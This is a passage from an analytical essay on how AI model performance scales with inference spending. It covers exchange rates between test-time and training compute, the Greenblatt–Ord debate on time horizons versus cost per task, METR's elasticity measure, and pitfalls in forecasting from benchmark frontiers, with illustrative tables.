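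Both numbers fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range of one to two, but this match is weak evidence. Each band of training compute spans half an order of magnitude, so models from two bands whose edges lie ten times apart can differ in training compute by 3 to 30 times. With 1.16 orders of magnitude more tokens, the exchange rate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.3. Most developers of closed models also don't publish their training compute, so the bands themselves are based on estimates.

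A larger model also uses more compute per token. If parameters grow with the square root of training compute, as the Chinchilla law roughly recommends, ten times the training compute gives a model 3.2 times as large. The smaller model then uses 14.4 times as many tokens but only 4.6 times as much compute, or 0.66 orders of magnitude more. However, the difference in compute per token depends on the models' design. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b, but it uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token.

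Those two models allow a cleaner comparison, since OpenAI released them together and both have low and high effort settings. The larger one scored higher on every benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more. Each rate of gain is estimated from only two effort settings.

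In this comparison, the larger model's advantage in slope was generally greatest on the harder benchmarks. If extra tokens help the larger model more, the smaller one falls further behind as both budgets grow. This suggests the opposite of Ruiloba Portilla's conclusion that test-time compute replaces training compute most effectively on harder tasks.

The type of training matters too. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated that 100 times the test-time compute helps as much as 10,000 times the compute for reinforcement learning. Using 10 times the test-time compute would then be worth 100 times the reinforcement learning compute, compared with about 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute in his earlier essay.

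His main evidence was the two panels of OpenAI's o1 chart, each of which he took to span about a hundredfold increase in compute. Accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80% with test-time compute and from 33% to 66% with training compute. If those readings were exact, matching the 60-point gain through training would take about 4,300 times the compute. Treating the training slope as exactly half the test-time slope gives 10,000 times. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also objects that better training algorithms can change the slope. In one small-scale study, a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO.

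### Larger tasks, or more compute for the same task

Exchange rates compare budgets at a fixed score, but newer models often take on longer tasks and use more tokens on them. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Greenblatt, Redwood Research, 2026) separates two reasons for the rising cost per task. A model may be completing tasks that would also have taken a person longer, or it may be using more compute relative to the cost of a person doing the same task. Greenblatt calls only the second inference scaling.

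Greenblatt plots the 50% time horizon against spending per task. The time horizon is METR's measure of the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. On logarithmic axes, the line for human workers has a slope of 1, because an eight-hour task costs eight times as much as a one-hour task. Greenblatt expects a model's curve to start with about the same slope and then flatten, as each further gain in task length takes a larger increase in spending. A better model's curve is slightly further left and stays steep for longer.

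His curves use invented data, and so does this table, which assumes that a person costs $100 an hour.

| Length of task | Older model | Share of human cost | Newer model | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $3 | 3% | $3 | 3% |
| 2 hours | $6 | 3% | $6 | 3% |
| 4 hours | $60 | 15% | $12 | 3% |
| 8 hours | out of reach | – | $24 | 3% |

A company that moves from two-hour tasks on the older model to eight-hour tasks on the newer one pays four times as much per task, but still 3% of what a person would cost. Another model generation could repeat that improvement. Moving from two-hour to four-hour tasks on the older model multiplies the cost per task by ten and uses up part of the gap between the model's cost and a person's, which a company can use only once.

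Greenblatt suspected that most of the progress in 2025 was repeatable. But he thought some advances, such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably came from spending much more relative to human cost.

Two months earlier, Ord had reached a gloomier view in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using a real chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. He divided spending by time horizon to get an hourly cost, and found each model's cheapest point, which he calls its sweet spot. Hourly costs at these points ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, even at their sweet spots. He called this moderate evidence that unsustainable spending had driven part of the trend in time horizons.

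Those dollar figures make the evidence look stronger than it is. METR estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from o1's price, and Ord himself suspected that the estimates were too high. The chart also shows the spending cap for each task, and many successful runs stop well below it. Dividing the cap by the time horizon therefore overstates the cost of a typical success.

In February 2026, Ord wrote in reply to Greenblatt's post that the early part of the real curves looked even better than linear. Judging by eye, he put some slopes at 5 or more, which would mean that doubling the spending makes the achievable tasks at least 32 times as long. He thought this strengthened the case for treating the two parts of the curve separately. One possible cause of the steep early slopes is the fixed cost of getting started, since an agent achieves almost nothing on a budget that doesn't cover that cost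 and a lot on a slightly larger one.

Ord also pointed out that the curves of successive OpenAI models cross. At small token budgets, he found o1 ahead of both o3 and GPT-5, although he had expected a model with more reinforcement learning to do better at every budget. On that evidence, a user with a small token budget might do better with o1.

Greenblatt answered that METR's chart doesn't show the best result available at each budget. Like METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5, the chart takes its small-budget results from runs that had a large budget, which penalises agents that hold back their answers. Ord accepted this. The crossings could therefore come from how METR drew the curves, and new runs at small budgets would show whether they are real.

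### Returns to expenditure and elasticity

A July 2026 METR note compares ways to measure an agent whose score depends on spending. The usual method is to report the score at one fixed budget. That works well if the score levels off early, because any reasonable budget then gives about the same result. If the score keeps rising with spending, it depends on the budget the evaluator happened to choose, and the ranking of two models can too.

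METR describes two common shapes for curves that keep rising. In a log-linear curve, each tenfold increase in spending adds a constant amount to the score. In a log-log curve, which is a power law, it multiplies the score by a constant factor. If an agent can complete one-hour tasks for $1 and two-hour tasks for $10, both shapes fit, because the tenfold increase in spending added an hour and also doubled the task length.

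| Spending per task | Log-linear returns | Log-log returns |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| $10 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| $100 | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| $1,000 | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| $10,000 | 5 hours | 16 hours |

A second agent might reach three hours at $10 and not improve with more spending. An evaluator who tests it against the agent in the last column at $10 will rank it first. At $1,000, it still completes only three-hour tasks, while the agent in the last column completes eight-hour ones.

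Elasticity is the percentage gain in the score for each 1% of extra spending at a given point on the curve, which is the slope when both axes are logarithmic. It stays at 0.30 in the log-log column but falls from 0.43 at $1 to 0.09 at $10,000 in the log-linear column, although every tenfold increase in spending there still adds an hour to the score.

Ord's figures for GPT-5 give a real example. He put its hourly cost at about $13 for 45-minute tasks and $120 for two-hour tasks, or $9.75 and $240 per task. Spending rises 24.6-fold and task length 2.67-fold, so

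elasticity = log(2.67) ÷ log(24.6) ≈ 0.31

On average over this range, spending 10% more increased the length of achievable tasks by about 3%, and doubling that length took 9.6 times the money. The uncertainty in GPT-5's price hardly matters here, because an error in it would change both costs by the same factor and leave the elasticity unchanged.

This is close to Greenblatt's guess that, on the flatter part of the curve for tasks that are easy to check, doubling the time horizon would take eight times the compute, an elasticity of one third. Ord says a model has reached saturation when its elasticity falls to about 0.1, a cutoff he admits is somewhat arbitrary. At that point, doubling the length of the tasks would take 1,024 times the money, even if the elasticity fell no further.

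If the score is a success rate and reliability matters most, METR suggests counting how many times the error rate has fallen tenfold. An agent whose success rate rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9% seems to be levelling off, but each step removes nine tenths of its remaining failures. Whether its curve has flattened depends on how much those last failures matter to the user.

### Forecasts that mix up models

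The simplest way to predict a new model's curve from its predecessor's is to shift the old curve left, which assumes that the ratio between the two models' token use is the same at every score. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI found that o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27%. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. O4-mini therefore needed about 8.6 times as many tokens at that score, but the ratio can be very different at another.

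In the table of task costs above, the newer model is no cheaper than the older one on two-hour tasks but costs a fifth as much on four-hour tasks. On eight-hour tasks, the older model cannot catch up at any budget. A forecast made by shifting the older model's curve would predict the savings on four-hour tasks but miss the gains on eight-hour tasks. It would also miss gains like those McFadyen and colleagues measured between generations, which came largely from solving new tasks and solving them more reliably.

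When the old model can already do a task, waiting for a newer model is a serious alternative to spending more on the old one. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more than o4-mini's, so the FrontierMath cost fell only about threefold, which is still equivalent to fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year, but cautions that benchmarks may overstate what small, cheap models can do. At that pace, a result that costs ten times too much today becomes affordable in 12 to 17 months.

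Other estimates of how fast costs fall differ enormously. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running Artificial Analysis's index at a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 73 a year. A weighted average of the same trends gave a factor of 32,000 a year, or 27 after removing one performance level that the very expensive o1 had distorted. A budget plan that depends on the exact rate is therefore unreliable.

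The opposite mistake is to read a frontier, made up of the best results from many models, as if it were the curve of one model. Here are three invented models tested at three budgets:

| Model | 100,000 tokens | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| 2025 model | 45% | 65% | 67% |
| 2026 model | 40% | 63% | 80% |
| Best result | 50% | 65% | 80% |

The best results rise by exactly 15 points per tenfold increase in tokens, but no single model follows that line. At 10 million tokens, the line gives 80%, while the 2024 model scores 52%. Extending the line to 100 million tokens gives 95%, but that forecast assumes a newer model as well as a larger budget, because each earlier step along the line also brought a newer model.

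Ruiloba Portilla's results over time should be read with the same care. For four benchmarks, he grouped the runs by half-year of release and averaged the ten best in each token band. The curves moved up from one period to the next, and in every period the gains shrank or stopped at large budgets. The slopes showed no consistent trend. The highest-scoring run generally used more tokens in later periods, which he takes as a sign that models can make use of larger budgets.

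Such a curve can plateau even if no single model has stopped improving. The highest token band may contain only weaker models that write a lot, because the strongest models have no runs there. Bands with few runs also look worse, because the ten best of 100 runs will usually beat the ten best of 12 even if the models are equally good on average. The growth in token budget is based on only the best run from each period, so the trend could reverse if two nearly tied models with very different token use swapped ranks.
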